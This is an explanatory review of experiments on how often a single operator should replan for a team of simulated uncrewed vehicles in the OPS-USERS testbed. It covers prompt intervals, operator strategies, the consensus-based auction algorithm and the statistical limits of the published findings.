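# Replanning frequency and mission performance when one operator supervises several uncrewed vehicles

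## How one operator replans for a team of uncrewed vehicles

An uncrewed aircraft or boat has usually needed several people to run it. Military researchers would like to reverse that ratio, so that one operator, perhaps a soldier in the field with a laptop, supervises several vehicles of different types. One person cannot fly several vehicles at once, so software called an automated planner does most of the work of assigning tasks, scheduling them and choosing routes. The operator judges the plans it proposes. No plan stays good for a whole mission, because the vehicles keep finding things and burning fuel, so the operator must repeatedly decide whether to look at a new plan and whether to adopt it.

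Frequent replanning can lower mission performance, even when the operator is free to reject new plans. In the simulator used in most research on this question, the planner can typically produce a new, theoretically improved plan about every ten seconds. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, found that rapid replanning can overwork the operator and worsen the whole system's performance. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, found lower mission scores when operators started out with very frequent prompts to replan, even though they could change the frequency themselves. Not every data set shows this pattern. Explaining it has to start with what happens in a single replan.

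### Goals instead of steering

The operator's job here is a form of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches and steps in when needed, while automation handles the moment-to-moment control. The amount of automation varies. A remote pilot with a stick and rudder controls the vehicle directly. An operator can also send a vehicle to a point by clicking on a map, and the onboard software works out how to get there. Goal-based control is more automated still. The operator approves tasks ("search this bay", "keep track of that truck") instead of commanding particular vehicles, and the automation decides which vehicle does each task and when.

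In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues regard this arrangement as critical if one person is to control several vehicles, because it cuts the operator's workload and saves attention for decisions that need knowledge and judgment. They argue that a person should stay involved because planning algorithms, though fast, are "brittle" and can account only for the quantifiable variables that their designers thought important. An operator may have a better idea of where an unseen target is, or may have just read a message that changes which targets matter. Some decisions, above all the release of weapons, also need a human's approval however good the software is.

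### The OPS-USERS mission

The simulator is OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance, where "UxV" means an uncrewed vehicle of any type). Researchers at MIT and the company Aurora Flight Sciences developed it, and its displays have also been used to control small real air and ground vehicles. In the experiments, the operator has four simulated vehicles: a rotary-wing uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), a fixed-wing UAV, a surface vessel that can travel only on water, and an armed UAV. The terrain is known from the start, but the targets are hidden and keep moving along paths not given to the operator or the vehicles in advance, so even a sensible search can miss some.

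Four types of task make up the mission: searching, tracking, striking and refuelling.

Searching is a shared job. The software divides the map into cells and stores, for each cell $i$, a probability $p_i(t)$ that at least one undiscovered target is there at time $t$. When a vehicle's sensor covers a fraction $f_i(t)$ of the cell, the probability falls:

$$p_i(t+1) = p_i(t)\,(1 - f_i(t))$$

If a cell had a 20% chance of containing a target and a vehicle has just searched half of it, the chance is now 10%. Because targets move, the software assumes that the probability of a target moving to a neighbouring cell in a time step is proportional to the target's expected speed, so a searched area gradually becomes worth searching again. Each vehicle picks the path with the best chance of revealing something new, but the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path, and in the experiment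 that Cummings and colleagues ran, the vehicles planned only four waypoints ahead. A vehicle may therefore keep searching nearby while a promising area farther away goes unvisited. The operator can correct this by creating a search task, an instruction to search a chosen place.

If a vehicle has more time than it needs to reach its next scheduled task, it either loiters or searches on the way, depending on a setting the operator chooses before the mission. How much ground a team covers therefore depends partly on how many other tasks its vehicles have.

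Tracking begins once a vehicle has found a target and the operator has labelled it hostile, unknown or friendly and given it a priority. Vehicles revisit the target at intervals, because following it continuously would keep them from other tasks. The software sets each interval by how quickly the uncertainty about the target's position grows. If the uncertainty grows too large, the software counts the target as lost and the vehicles must find it again. A hostile target also creates a strike task, which the operator must approve and only the armed UAV can carry out. Refuelling is entirely automatic, and the planner treats it as a hard constraint on everything else.

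### From new information to new assignments

Clare and colleagues distinguish two levels of planning, and what "replanning" means depends on which level changes. The strategic-level plan is the list of tasks that the operator has approved, and the tactical-level plan divides those tasks among the vehicles. A planner at the ground control station helps the operator with the strategic plan, and software on board the vehicles handles the tactical one.

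Suppose the surface vessel comes across a boat. The operator looks at the sensor image, labels the boat hostile and gives it high priority. This creates tasks that were not in the plan the operator approved, so the ground planner works out a new schedule that includes them. It then compares the predicted scores of the new and current schedules. If the gain is large enough, the operator gets a replan prompt. A button on the map display turns green and flashes, and an alert sounds.

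The improvement needed to prompt the operator has varied. Cummings and colleagues describe a threshold of 10%. *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare's later MIT doctoral thesis (2013), gives 5%. Some threshold is necessary because an optimizing algorithm will rate a plan as better even if the improvement is only 1%, which is too small to justify a prompt. All else equal, the lower threshold produces more prompts and lets through smaller gains. Some experiments overrode the threshold in practice, holding back new plans so that prompts came at fixed intervals of about 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Both thresholds apply to the predicted gain in the planner's objective function, the formula the software uses to rate plans. If that formula leaves out something the operator cares about, a plan rated 10% better may not be better.

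The operator can ignore the prompt, and can also press the button without one. Pressing it opens the Schedule Comparison Tool, which shows three shapes side by side: gray for the current schedule, green for the planner's proposal, and blue for a working schedule that starts out identical to the proposal. Within each shape, a grid shows roughly how much area the vehicles would search under that schedule, and a ladder shows what percentage of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would take on. More color in a shape means a better plan, so the operator can compare plans at a glance.

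If the proposal leaves out a task that the operator wants done, the operator can run a "what if" query by dragging the task into a triangle in the middle of the screen. The planner then tries to build a schedule that includes it, and the blue shape changes to show the consequences. If there isn't enough time or fuel, or higher-priority tasks have already taken up the vehicles, the task pops back out. The version in Clare's thesis also had a panel for changing the objective function, so an operator could, for example, give finding new targets priority over watching old ones.

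The operator then accepts a schedule or cancels to keep the current one. Replanning takes time away from watching the map. In the experiment by Cummings and colleagues, the two displays alternated on a single screen, to mimic a soldier with only a laptop, so an operator comparing schedules could not watch the vehicles.

When the operator accepts a plan, the vehicles receive a prioritized list of tasks, without orders about which vehicle should do each task. New tasks stay at the ground station until the operator accepts, so the operator's timing directly affects the mission. If the operator delays replanning by a minute, the vehicles may start tracking or attacking the boat a minute late. Meanwhile, they continue executing the last approved plan and search when they have time to spare.

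### How the vehicles divide the list

The vehicles divide the approved tasks among themselves by auction, using the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced CBBA for fleets with no central controller. In the bidding phase, each vehicle builds the schedule of tasks with the highest total value to it, and bids on each task the amount that task adds to the schedule's value. In the conflict-resolution phase, neighbouring vehicles exchange bids, and each contested task goes to the highest bidder. Vehicles that lose a task revise their schedules, and the two phases repeat until no assignment changes.

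A small example with made-up numbers shows why one round of bidding may not be enough. A helicopter and a fixed-wing plane have two tasks to divide, tracking a truck and searching a bay. Each plans to track the truck first and then search the bay, and bids the points each task would add to its plan. The helicopter bids 10 for the truck and 4 for the bay, and the plane bids 8 and 5. After they exchange bids, the helicopter keeps the truck and gives up the bay. The plane loses the truck and also withdraws its bid for the bay, because that bid assumed a detour to the truck first. Flying straight to the bay is worth 7, so the plane bids that instead. The helicopter can still bid only 4 for the bay, so after the second exchange the helicopter has the truck and the plane has the bay, for a total of 17 points.

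In this auction, each vehicle needs only the other's bids, not its position or route. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about how tasks are scored, the auction always reaches an assignment without conflicts, and they set a limit on how poor that assignment can be. The vehicles do need a network that can carry messages between any two of them. In OPS-USERS, the algorithm can produce plans for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second. Guillet, Grand and Lesire have extended CBBA so that one participant can bid on behalf of another, which allows a team to be fully decentralized, completely controlled by a human, or anything in between.

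The vehicles can revise their division of labor without waiting for the operator. Once a second they share their positions, planned paths and latest estimates of where the targets are. If the truck turns round and drives toward the plane, the two aircraft can swap tasks faster than they could get permission, even if the link to the ground station has dropped out. The swap changes the tactical plan but not the strategic plan. Tasks in OPS-USERS can therefore be reassigned either when the operator accepts a new task list or when the vehicles adjust the old one themselves. Repeated reassignment, or churn, wastes the work already done on abandoned tasks and is one suspected drawback of replanning too often.

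The parts of the loop run at very different speeds. The vehicles update every second, and the ground planner could offer a plan about every ten seconds, or about sixty in a ten-minute mission. The operator has to compare schedules in addition to reading images, typing replies to headquarters and approving missile launches.

### What the experiments measure

Researchers using OPS-USERS judge a mission by four scores:

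- the percentage of the area that the vehicles covered;
- the percentage of targets that they found;
- the percentage of time for which they kept track of targets once found;
- the number of hostile targets destroyed.

The scores can move in different directions, so a claim that replanning "lowers performance" is incomplete without specifying which ones. A vehicle that keeps returning to a known target has less time to search new ground. A team could also sweep a large area that is mostly empty, so Cummings and colleagues use the number of targets found to measure the quality of the search and the area covered to measure only its extent. The operator's influence also varies by score. The operator can use search tasks to steer vehicles toward neglected places, while the software does most of the tracking once a target is found.

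The usual measure of workload is utilization, the percentage of mission time in which the operator is busy. An operator counts as busy while creating search tasks, identifying and labelling targets, approving weapons launches, exchanging chat messages with the command center, or replanning in the Schedule Comparison Tool. Watching the map does not count, so an operator who spends a minute looking at the display and trying to work out where a lost target has gone is recorded as idle for that minute. Time in the comparison tool counts in full, so an operator who replans more often will show higher utilization almost by definition, unless they spend less time on each replan or on other activities. High utilization with a low score is a reason to suspect overload, but it doesn't establish that overload caused the low score.

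### Prompts, replans and accepted plans

The phrase "replanning rate" causes much of the confusion in this subject because it can refer to different things. The prompt interval is the time between the planner's alerts. The actual replan interval is the time between occasions when the operator opens the Schedule Comparison Tool, with or without an alert. Clare and colleagues define replanning as choosing to compare the suggested strategic plan with the current one, even if the operator then selects "cancel". How often the operator accepts a plan, and so changes the vehicles' instructions, is separate from both intervals.

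Prompts, replans and new task lists may not correspond one to one, even when there are as many replans as prompts. In a ten-minute mission with a prompt every 30 seconds, for example, the operator might answer twelve of the twenty prompts, ignore eight, and open the tool eight more times unprompted. That makes twenty replans, one every 30 seconds on average, so the averages alone would wrongly suggest that the operator had followed the prompts faithfully. If the operator accepts fifteen of the plans and cancels the other five, the vehicles get a new task list every 40 seconds on average.

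The distinction matters because each step could harm performance in a different way. An alert can break the operator's concentration even if nobody presses the button. Comparing schedules takes time even if the operator then cancels. The vehicles can receive a new task list only if the operator accepts a plan. An experiment that varies the prompt interval and records a lower score shows that prompting matters under those conditions, but not which step lowered the score.

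Operators do not always replan at the rate the software prompts them to. Cummings and colleagues (2010) described their manipulation as increasing "automation replanning rates", but they varied how often the software prompted operators to replan. They found that operators who ignored the prompts and imposed rapid replans of their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

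## The experiment with replan prompts every 30, 45 and 120 seconds

The claim that rapid replanning lowers performance comes from an experiment in which 31 people supervised the four OPS-USERS vehicles with a replan prompt every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Clare, Hart and Cummings presented it at a 2010 meeting of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. They also published the paper on human-automation consensus in *Human Factors* that year. Cummings and colleagues list the US Office of Naval Research and Aurora Flight Sciences, which helped develop the simulator, as sponsors.

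Participants trained for about half an hour, first with a self-paced slide tutorial and then in a practice session. Each then ran three ten-minute missions, one at each prompt interval, so differences between the intervals can't be due to better operators being assigned to one of them. The researchers also varied the order of the intervals from person to person. After so little training, participants were probably still improving during their third mission, and a fixed order would have made the last interval look better than it was.

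The researchers held back the planner's new plans until the interval passed, so prompts came on schedule, with a standard deviation of about five seconds. Clare and colleagues explain that the purpose was to control how much work the prompts created. A ten-minute mission contained about 20 prompts at the 30-second interval, 13 at 45 seconds and 5 at 120 seconds. Participants could also open the Schedule Comparison Tool whenever they liked. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that a planner in real use would be unlikely to produce plans so regularly.

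Holding plans back made the prompts less frequent, but it probably also made each new plan a bigger improvement on the old one, because the vehicles find more targets and burn more fuel in two minutes than in thirty seconds. The experiment therefore compared frequent prompts offering small improvements with infrequent prompts offering larger ones. Designers may face the same choice, but this makes it harder to separate the harm done by an interruption from the benefit of a better plan.

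### Workload rose and performance fell

The main result was that higher rates of replan prompting led to higher workload and lower system performance, according to Maere, Clare and Cummings in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Clare and colleagues report that the prompt interval had a statistically significant effect on utilization, and that operators were busier when the intervals were shorter.

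The workload result is unsurprising because utilization includes time spent in the comparison tool. The performance result is more informative because the scoring method doesn't guarantee it. An operator who looks at more plans could just as well have found more targets, since each look is a chance to replace an outdated plan.

In the master's thesis *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) attributed the effect on workload and performance to how often the operator replanned. Two years later, Clare and colleagues attributed it instead to how often the operator was prompted to replan, which is what the researchers had varied. The difference matters because most operators skipped some prompts or replanned at other times.

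Clare and colleagues say that participants in the 120-second missions generally could not wait the full two minutes between replans, and suggest that they may have been bored. So although the 30-second missions had four times as many prompts as the 120-second missions, the difference in actual replans was presumably smaller. If replanning itself harms performance, comparing missions by prompt interval would understate the harm from a given increase in replanning.

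### Consenters, mixed consenters and dissenters

The researchers used statistical clustering, which groups people by similarities in their recorded data rather than by preset categories, to see who had followed the prompts. Only nine of the 31 participants, whom the researchers called consenters, had reliably evaluated the planner's proposals at their assigned intervals. The other 22 were either mixed consenters, who followed the prompts only some of the time, or dissenters, who largely ignored them. Clare and colleagues reported that at least a third of operators ignored the intervals, which would be at least 11 people.

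Consenters followed the timing of the replan prompts but did not always accept the proposed plans. They disagreed with about 30% of the proposals and used "what if" queries to make slightly different plans. A consenter who answered every prompt in all three missions would have seen about 38 proposals and changed roughly a dozen. Cummings and colleagues later renamed the group "collaborators" for this reason. A dissenter might have liked most of the proposals but preferred to view them at other times.

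The nine consenters performed significantly better than the other 22 participants. Clare adds that they also had a lower workload, even though they followed the prompts and dissenters did not. This may be because some operators who ignored the prompts replanned rapidly on their own.

A participant who opened the comparison tool every 25 seconds, whatever the planner did, would replan about 24 times in each of the three missions, whether there were 5 prompts or 20. The alerts might still be distracting, but in a sample with many such participants, the prompt interval would be a poor measure of how often people replanned.

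The experiment allows two comparisons: the same people at the three prompt intervals, and consenters against everyone else on the same schedule of prompts. Both seem to count against rapid replanning, but the researchers controlled only the prompts, and people could have been consenters for almost any reason.

### Gaming, military experience and frustration

Consenters played video games more than average and had no military experience. Cummings and colleagues connect the lack of military experience with attitudes, noting that the participants with military experience held negative views of uncrewed vehicles. In the 2010 paper, they found that negative attitudes to UAVs were associated with poor performance, and that participants with video game experience tended to collaborate more with the automation. They thought the results had implications for selecting and training operators.

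Selecting operators on this basis would be risky. Gaming, military service and opinions of UAVs may well overlap, and a sample of 31 is too small to separate their effects with any confidence. Someone with years of gaming may be quicker with an unfamiliar display, more willing to follow an alert, or more interested in doing well at a simulated mission. Each would produce the same correlation, but they suggest different remedies. Training might make up for slowness with the display, but it might do much less for an officer who distrusts handing tasks to a planner, and soldiers are among the system's intended users.

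Later evidence also weakens the case for gamers as ideal operators. In doctoral research, Clare found that people who often played computer and video games were more prone to trust the automation too much. Gamers primed to start with lower trust performed 10% better than gamers primed to start with higher trust. So the willingness to cooperate that seemed to help in the first experiment may hurt performance when the planner is wrong. The priming result also suggests that an operator's attitude can be changed, at least for the length of an experiment, which would make training more attractive than selecting operators for their gaming experience.

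In surveys after each mission, 11 participants (about 35%) expressed frustration with the planner. Clare reports that they did not always understand what it was doing, and that a few asked for a way to change how it worked. One wrote that the automation was "not very smart" and didn't share the participant's priorities. Another described a clash between what they wanted the UAVs to do and what the algorithm had decided. Clare notes that in a study by Hanson and others, operators using a different scheduler for several UAVs also wanted to know why the algorithm recommended what it did.

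The number of frustrated participants is close to the minimum number who ignored the prompts, but these figures alone can't establish that they were the same people. Even if they were, we wouldn't know whether they became frustrated before or after they started ignoring the prompts. A participant who thought the planner had the wrong priorities might stop waiting for its prompts, but someone who had just had a bad mission might also blame the planner in the survey that followed.

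The complaints led to a further experiment, in which Clare gave 30 participants missions where they could, under some conditions, change what the planner tried to optimize. They rated their performance and confidence highest when they could choose several objectives at once, but overall performance and workload did not differ significantly between the adjustable planner and the ordinary one. Letting operators express their priorities apparently made them happier with their work without making a measurable difference to the mission, so frustration may be a poor explanation for the low scores in the first experiment. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, and the second did not randomly assign participants to be frustrated.

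### Did rapid replanning cause the lower scores?

The gap in scores between consenters and the other participants doesn't establish that the timing of replans affected performance, for several reasons. The simplest is that the consenters may have been more skilled. Cummings and colleagues describe them as the participants who followed instructions to evaluate plans at the set intervals. After half an hour of training, they may have followed the instructions partly because they understood them. People who understood the system better would probably score higher even if the timing of replans made no difference.

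Poor performance could also cause rapid replanning. An operator who keeps losing targets, or who notices a large unsearched area late in the mission, has good reason to open the comparison tool repeatedly. Within a single mission, each could lead to the other, with a lost target prompting a replan and the replan drawing attention away from the map while another target is lost. An average for the whole mission can't show which happened first.

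It is also unclear what the dissenters saw when they replanned early. If the plans that the researchers were holding back stayed hidden until the next scheduled prompt, an early visit to the tool would have taken time and been of little use. The dissenters' trouble would then come partly from the experimental timetable, and they might not have the same trouble with a system that showed its latest plan on request.

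The researchers identified the groups after the missions were over. This is a reasonable way to explore unexpected behavior, and it led to the important finding that most people did not use the planner as its designers intended. But a different clustering method, or clustering on different measures, might have produced different groups. A stronger test would define a consenter in advance and apply that definition to new participants. To learn whether consenting helps, researchers could randomly require some people to replan only when prompted.

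Comparing each consenter's own missions gives better evidence. Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients in a trial don't take their pills. They can compare everyone by assigned treatment, which measures the effect of being prescribed the drug, or look only at the patients who took it, who may differ from the rest in other ways. Here, each consenter went through all three intervals and more or less followed each one, so comparing the same person's 30-second and 120-second missions shows the difference between rapid and infrequent replanning while holding skill, gaming experience and attitude roughly constant.

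The table below gives the statistics that Cummings and colleagues published for this group. In it, $p$ is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the interval had no effect, and the researchers counted values below 0.05 as significant. The overall tests for the three mission scores also include missions by an "obedient operator", a person who accepted every plan immediately.

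| Measure | Overall effect of interval | 30 s compared with 120 s | 45 s compared with 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | $F = 1.7$, $p = 0.171$ | Lower at 30 s, $p = 0.002$ | No significant difference, $p = 0.355$ |
| Targets found | $F = 0.470$, $p = 0.628$ | Lower at 30 s, $p = 0.046$ | No significant difference, $p = 0.891$ |
| Hostile targets destroyed | $F = 1.36$, $p = 0.272$ | | |
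| Utilization | $F = 2.817$, $p = 0.080$ | | |

With a prompt every 30 seconds, consenters covered less ground and found fewer targets than with one every 120 seconds. The interval made no significant difference to the number of hostile targets destroyed. Operators had little to do in destroying a target, because once someone had labelled it hostile, the armed UAV followed it until the order to fire arrived. The software kept track of found targets 79–99% of the time, and operators could help only by sending vehicles to look for lost targets.

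So the loss was in searching, where the operator's judgment can make the most difference. But the interval also affects the vehicles directly, because with frequent replanning they receive tracking and strike tasks sooner and have less spare time to search. Consenters could therefore have searched less area in their 30-second missions even if they were thinking just as clearly.

The workload figure gives no sign that they were struggling either. Consenters were busy for 44% of the mission on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research had found performance falling. Their utilization did not differ significantly between intervals ($p = 0.080$), although it did in the full group of 31. With only nine consenters, the test could easily have missed a real increase. Still, if a consenter made 15 more replans in the 30-second mission and spent four seconds on each, that would add a minute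 of busy time, or ten percentage points in a ten-minute mission. Either the comparisons were very quick or the consenters spent less time on other activities.

The drop in searching is less certain than the smallest $p$-values suggest. In the overall tests, the interval had no significant effect on area covered or targets found. The evidence comes from comparing the three intervals in pairs, and making three comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. The usual correction multiplies each $p$-value by three. If the published values don't already include it, applying it raises the $p$-value for area covered to 0.006, which is still significant, and the one for targets found to 0.138, which is not.

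Three intervals are too few to locate a turning point in performance. Cummings and colleagues say that performance appeared to level off between 45 and 120 seconds, which might suggest that it suffers only at intervals somewhere below 45 seconds. But results at 45 seconds can fail to differ significantly from those at both 30 and 120 seconds, particularly with nine people. The best interval could also lie in the wide gap between 45 and 120 seconds.

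### Maps, order and the length of the missions

Each participant's three missions used different scenarios, so that nobody could rely on remembering target locations from an earlier mission. Cummings and colleagues describe the scenarios as similar in difficulty. They do not specify in their account of the design whether each scenario appeared equally often with each interval, which could matter a great deal. If the 30-second missions always used a map with more targets hidden in remote corners, operators would find fewer targets in those missions even if the interval itself had no effect. Changing the order of the missions would not help, because the 30-second interval would still be paired with the harder map. If each map was paired with every interval across the participants, modest differences in difficulty would mostly average out.

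The order of the intervals is a problem for the consenters in particular. Three intervals can be arranged in six orders, and the researchers could divide the 31 participants almost evenly among them. They could not do so for the nine consenters, because they did not know who the consenters would be until afterwards. If several of these nine happened to begin with the 30-second interval, some of the drop would come from lack of practice. The researchers could check this from their records by testing whether the effect remains after they allow for each mission's position in the sequence.

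The results for consenters come from 27 missions, a total of four and a half hours of simulated operations. In the 120-second missions, the fifth and last prompt would have come just as time ran out, so a consenter had perhaps four useful chances to follow the planner's timetable. Misjudging one plan could affect a large part of the mission. Short missions also leave little time for habits to form. An operator on a long shift might learn to judge a new plan in a second or two, so that frequent prompts took up less time, or might grow so used to the alert that they stopped noticing it.

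## What changed when operators could set the prompt interval

Many people in the first experiment had ignored the planner's timetable, so the researchers next let operators choose their own. Maere and colleagues presented the follow-up at a symposium on human-machine systems in France in August 2010, and Clare and colleagues published a fuller account two years later. The map display now had a dial for setting the prompt interval anywhere from 1 to 360 seconds, which was three times the longest interval in the first experiment. A manual setting turned the prompts off, but the operator could still ask for a new plan at any time.

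The dial changed only how often the planner alerted the operator to a new plan. It did not change how much the vehicles could do on their own, so Clare and colleagues distinguish it from "adjustable autonomy", in which the operator changes how much the automation does, and from "adaptive automation", in which the software makes that change.

Twenty-nine people aged 18 to 31 took part, about a third of them with military experience. Each ran three 15-minute missions, one with the dial starting at 30 seconds, one at 45 and one at 120, in an order that varied from person to person. Sixteen had used the simulator in an earlier experiment at least a month before. The other 13 practiced for half an hour immediately beforehand, on a version without the dial.

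### How people used the dial

Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions (62%). Two operators never used it, and nine used it in only one mission. The totals imply that nine of the remaining 18 used it in two missions and nine in all three. In missions where operators used the dial, they changed it an average of 2.4 times, or about once every six minutes.

Operators were least willing to leave the prompt interval at 120 seconds. When a mission started at that setting, 21 of the 29 operators changed it, compared with 17 when it started at 30 seconds and 16 when it started at 45. Nine operators used the dial in only one mission, and for seven of them it was the mission that started at 120 seconds. Clare and colleagues interpreted this as the same impatience that operators had shown in the first experiment's 120-second missions.

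Boredom, the suggested explanation, is only one possibility. Someone who has just labelled a target hostile has a good reason not to wait two minutes before sending out the strike task. Operators could also have replanned sooner by pressing the button, without changing the interval, so shortening it suggests that they wanted more frequent reminders or wanted to know sooner when the planner had a better plan.

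To summarize the settings in each mission, the researchers calculated a time-weighted average of the prompt interval:

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i t_i$$

Here $p_i$ is an interval the operator chose, $t_i$ is how long it stayed in effect, and $T$ is the length of the mission. An operator who set the interval to 30 seconds for five minutes and 120 seconds for ten minutes would have an average interval of 90 seconds.

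| | Started at 30 s | Started at 45 s | Started at 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who left the dial alone | 12 of 29 | 13 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Time-weighted average interval: mean | 65 s | 70 s | 102 s |
| Time-weighted average interval: median | 30 s | 45 s | 93 s |
| Final setting: mean | 71 s | 81 s | 94 s |
| Final setting: median | 30 s | 45 s | 69 s |

The mean and median intervals were quite different. When the interval started at 30 seconds, the mean was more than twice the median, because some operators chose much longer intervals while the typical operator stayed close to 30 seconds. One operator who spent the whole mission at 360 seconds would raise the mean of 26 missions by about 13 seconds.

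The time-weighted averages leave out ten missions in which the operator switched the prompts off at some point, because "off" has no interval to average. In six of those missions, the operator later switched them back on. The other four came from two operators, one of whom finished all three missions with the prompts off.

### The framing effect

Operators tended to stay near the interval they were given, which Clare and colleagues call a "framing" effect. The starting interval had a clear effect on the time-weighted average interval ($\chi^2 = 15.261$, $p < 0.001$) in a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the missions and checks whether the average ranks in the three groups differ by more than chance would explain.

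Part of this effect is inertia. In 33 of the 77 missions in the test, the operator never changed the interval, so the average equaled the starting value. The average also includes the time before the operator's first change. If an operator disliked the 120-second setting but was too busy to change it for five minutes, those five minutes would still move the average toward 120 seconds and make the setting look more acceptable to the operator than it was.

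The effect was weaker in the final settings, which avoid the second problem, but still significant ($p = 0.041$). The mean final settings were 71, 81 and 94 seconds, closer together than the averages for the whole mission. Operators seem to have drifted toward similar intervals, and a longer mission might have brought them closer still. But the median final setting after a 30-second start was still 30 seconds, so many operators either found that interval acceptable or never got round to changing it.

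Some operators may also have taken the starting interval as advice. A new user could reasonably assume that the system's designers had picked a sensible setting, especially in an experiment where someone had just explained how it worked. If so, the framing effect might fade as operators learned from experience which interval suited them. The 16 experienced participants did end up with longer intervals than the other 13, though the difference narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.061$).

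In 2010, Maere and colleagues described the operators differently, reporting that they favored particular replan intervals regardless of the interval they started with. The two descriptions are compatible if the first is about how often people actually replanned and the second is about the prompt interval they set. Clare and colleagues found that the starting interval had no significant effect on the mean actual replan interval ($p = 0.466$), and concluded that operators had their own preferences about how often to replan, regardless of the prompts.

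### Scores still depended on the starting interval

| Score | Result | Kruskal-Wallis test |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | Fewest after a 30 s start | $\chi^2 = 18.368$, $p < 0.001$ |
| Time targets were tracked | Least after a 30 s start | $\chi^2 = 17.947$, $p < 0.001$ |
| Hostile targets destroyed | Most after a 45 s start | $\chi^2 = 26.936$, $p < 0.001$ |
| Area covered | No significant difference | $p = 0.214$ |

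These differences are too large to dismiss as chance. Clare and colleagues took them to confirm that prompting too rapidly, even at the start, can lower performance. They also concluded that starting with a 45-second interval gave the best performance, but only the results for hostile targets support that conclusion. For targets found and tracking time, they list the 45- and 120-second starts together as the better conditions.

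The follow-up also matches the first experiment only in part, because the drop in targets found is the only one that appears in both. In the first experiment, performance at 30 seconds was worse in area covered and targets found, but not in hostile targets destroyed. In the follow-up, the number of hostile targets destroyed differed most, and the area covered did not differ significantly.

### The same replanning rate, but different scores

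There is little evidence that operators who started at 30 seconds scored low because they replanned too often and became overworked. Average replan intervals did not differ significantly between the three starting intervals, and neither did utilization ($p = 0.318$). The time-weighted average of the prompt interval did not correlate significantly with any of the four scores.

A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a real difference. The Kruskal-Wallis test treats the 87 missions as if a different person had flown each one, but 29 people flew three each. A test that compared each operator's missions with one another would probably have been more sensitive. But the actual replan intervals varied little from person to person, with standard deviations of 6.5, 9.5 and 13.0 seconds after the 30-, 45- and 120-second starts. With 29 missions in each group, the Kruskal-Wallis test would probably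 still have detected a gap of about eight seconds between the 30- and 120-second averages.

That gap is small compared with the 90 seconds between the starting intervals, but it could matter if people were replanning quickly. An operator who replans every 24 seconds opens the comparison tool about 37 times in 15 minutes, and one who replans every 32 seconds does so about 28 times. So the experiment doesn't rule out a modest difference in replanning, but a difference too small to detect would be unlikely to produce such clear differences in the scores.

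The lack of correlation between the average prompt interval and the scores is weaker evidence, because the average does not reliably show how many prompts a person received. If an operator spent the first half of a 15-minute mission at a 30-second interval and the second half at 360 seconds, the time-weighted average would be 195 seconds, which suggests four or five prompts. The operator would actually get about 16, nearly all of them in the first half. Counting prompts would have been a better way to look for harm from prompting.

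The prompt interval was also only loosely related to how often operators replanned. Those who set longer intervals tended to replan less often, but the rank correlation was 0.325 ($p = 0.004$), so one ranking accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. Clare and colleagues describe the two as closely aligned and suggest that operators were more likely to follow prompts they had set themselves. The correlation could equally have arisen because people who liked frequent replanning chose shorter intervals.

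Maere and colleagues found that with more replanning, the team destroyed more targets but tracked them less well. More replanning could plausibly lead to more strikes, because a strike task reaches the armed UAV only after the operator accepts a plan. They write that replanning caused these changes, but the operators chose how often to replan. An operator who had found several hostile targets would have more reason to open the replanning tool and more targets to destroy.

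### What else could explain the gap

The spread of replanning rates did differ significantly between starting intervals ($p < 0.001$). Nearly all operators who started at 30 seconds replanned at similar rates, while those who started at 120 seconds ranged from rapid to infrequent replanning. These figures compare operators' mission averages, so they don't show whether any one operator replanned at regular intervals.

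The group whose replanning rates varied most did better on targets found and tracking time, but variety doesn't raise scores by itself. If there were a single best rate and scores fell on either side of it, that group should have done worse than a group with the same average rate and less variety. Variety would help only if different people did best at different rates, or if the right rate depended on how the mission was going. Starting with a long interval might then let people find a rate that suited them, while a prompt every 30 seconds pushed everyone toward the same rate. The researchers could look for this by checking whether the fastest and slowest replanners both did well in the missions that started at 120 seconds.

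Interruptions are another possible explanation. If operators left the interval at its starting value, they would receive about 30 prompts per mission at 30 seconds, 20 at 45 seconds and seven at 120 seconds. If they replanned equally often in all three conditions, they must have ignored more prompts when the interval started at 30 seconds, or at least heard more of them while busy with something else. Utilization would not measure this distraction. The correlation with the scores excluded the ten missions in which operators switched off the prompts. Those missions might have helped test this explanation, but they would not have settled it, because few operators used that setting and they had chosen it themselves.

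Two operators could finish a mission with the same average replan interval even if one sent out urgent tasks sooner. If a vehicle finds a hostile target ten seconds after the operator last accepted a plan, an operator who waits for the next 30-second prompt leaves the strike task at the ground station for about another 20 seconds. One who has stopped relying on prompts might replan as soon as the target is labelled, then leave the planner alone for a minute. The simulator recorded every action, so the researchers could have measured how long tasks waited for approval after each starting interval, which would be a more direct test than comparing averages.

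The most worrying possibility, which also applies to the first experiment, is that the 30-second missions used a different map from the others. Clare and colleagues describe the follow-up's scenarios as similar in difficulty but don't specify how they paired them with the starting intervals.

The teams covered similar amounts of ground in all three conditions but found fewer targets after the 30-second start. This fits the explanation that the targets on that map were harder to find, but it could also have happened because distracted operators sent vehicles to less promising places.

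The effect on strikes is also surprisingly large, given that operators have little influence over them. The test statistics imply that the starting interval accounts for about 31% of the variation in the ranking of missions by hostile targets destroyed, but only about 20% of the variation in the ranking by average prompt interval, which the dial directly controlled. A map with more hostile targets, or with hostile targets nearer the armed UAV, could easily produce a difference like that.

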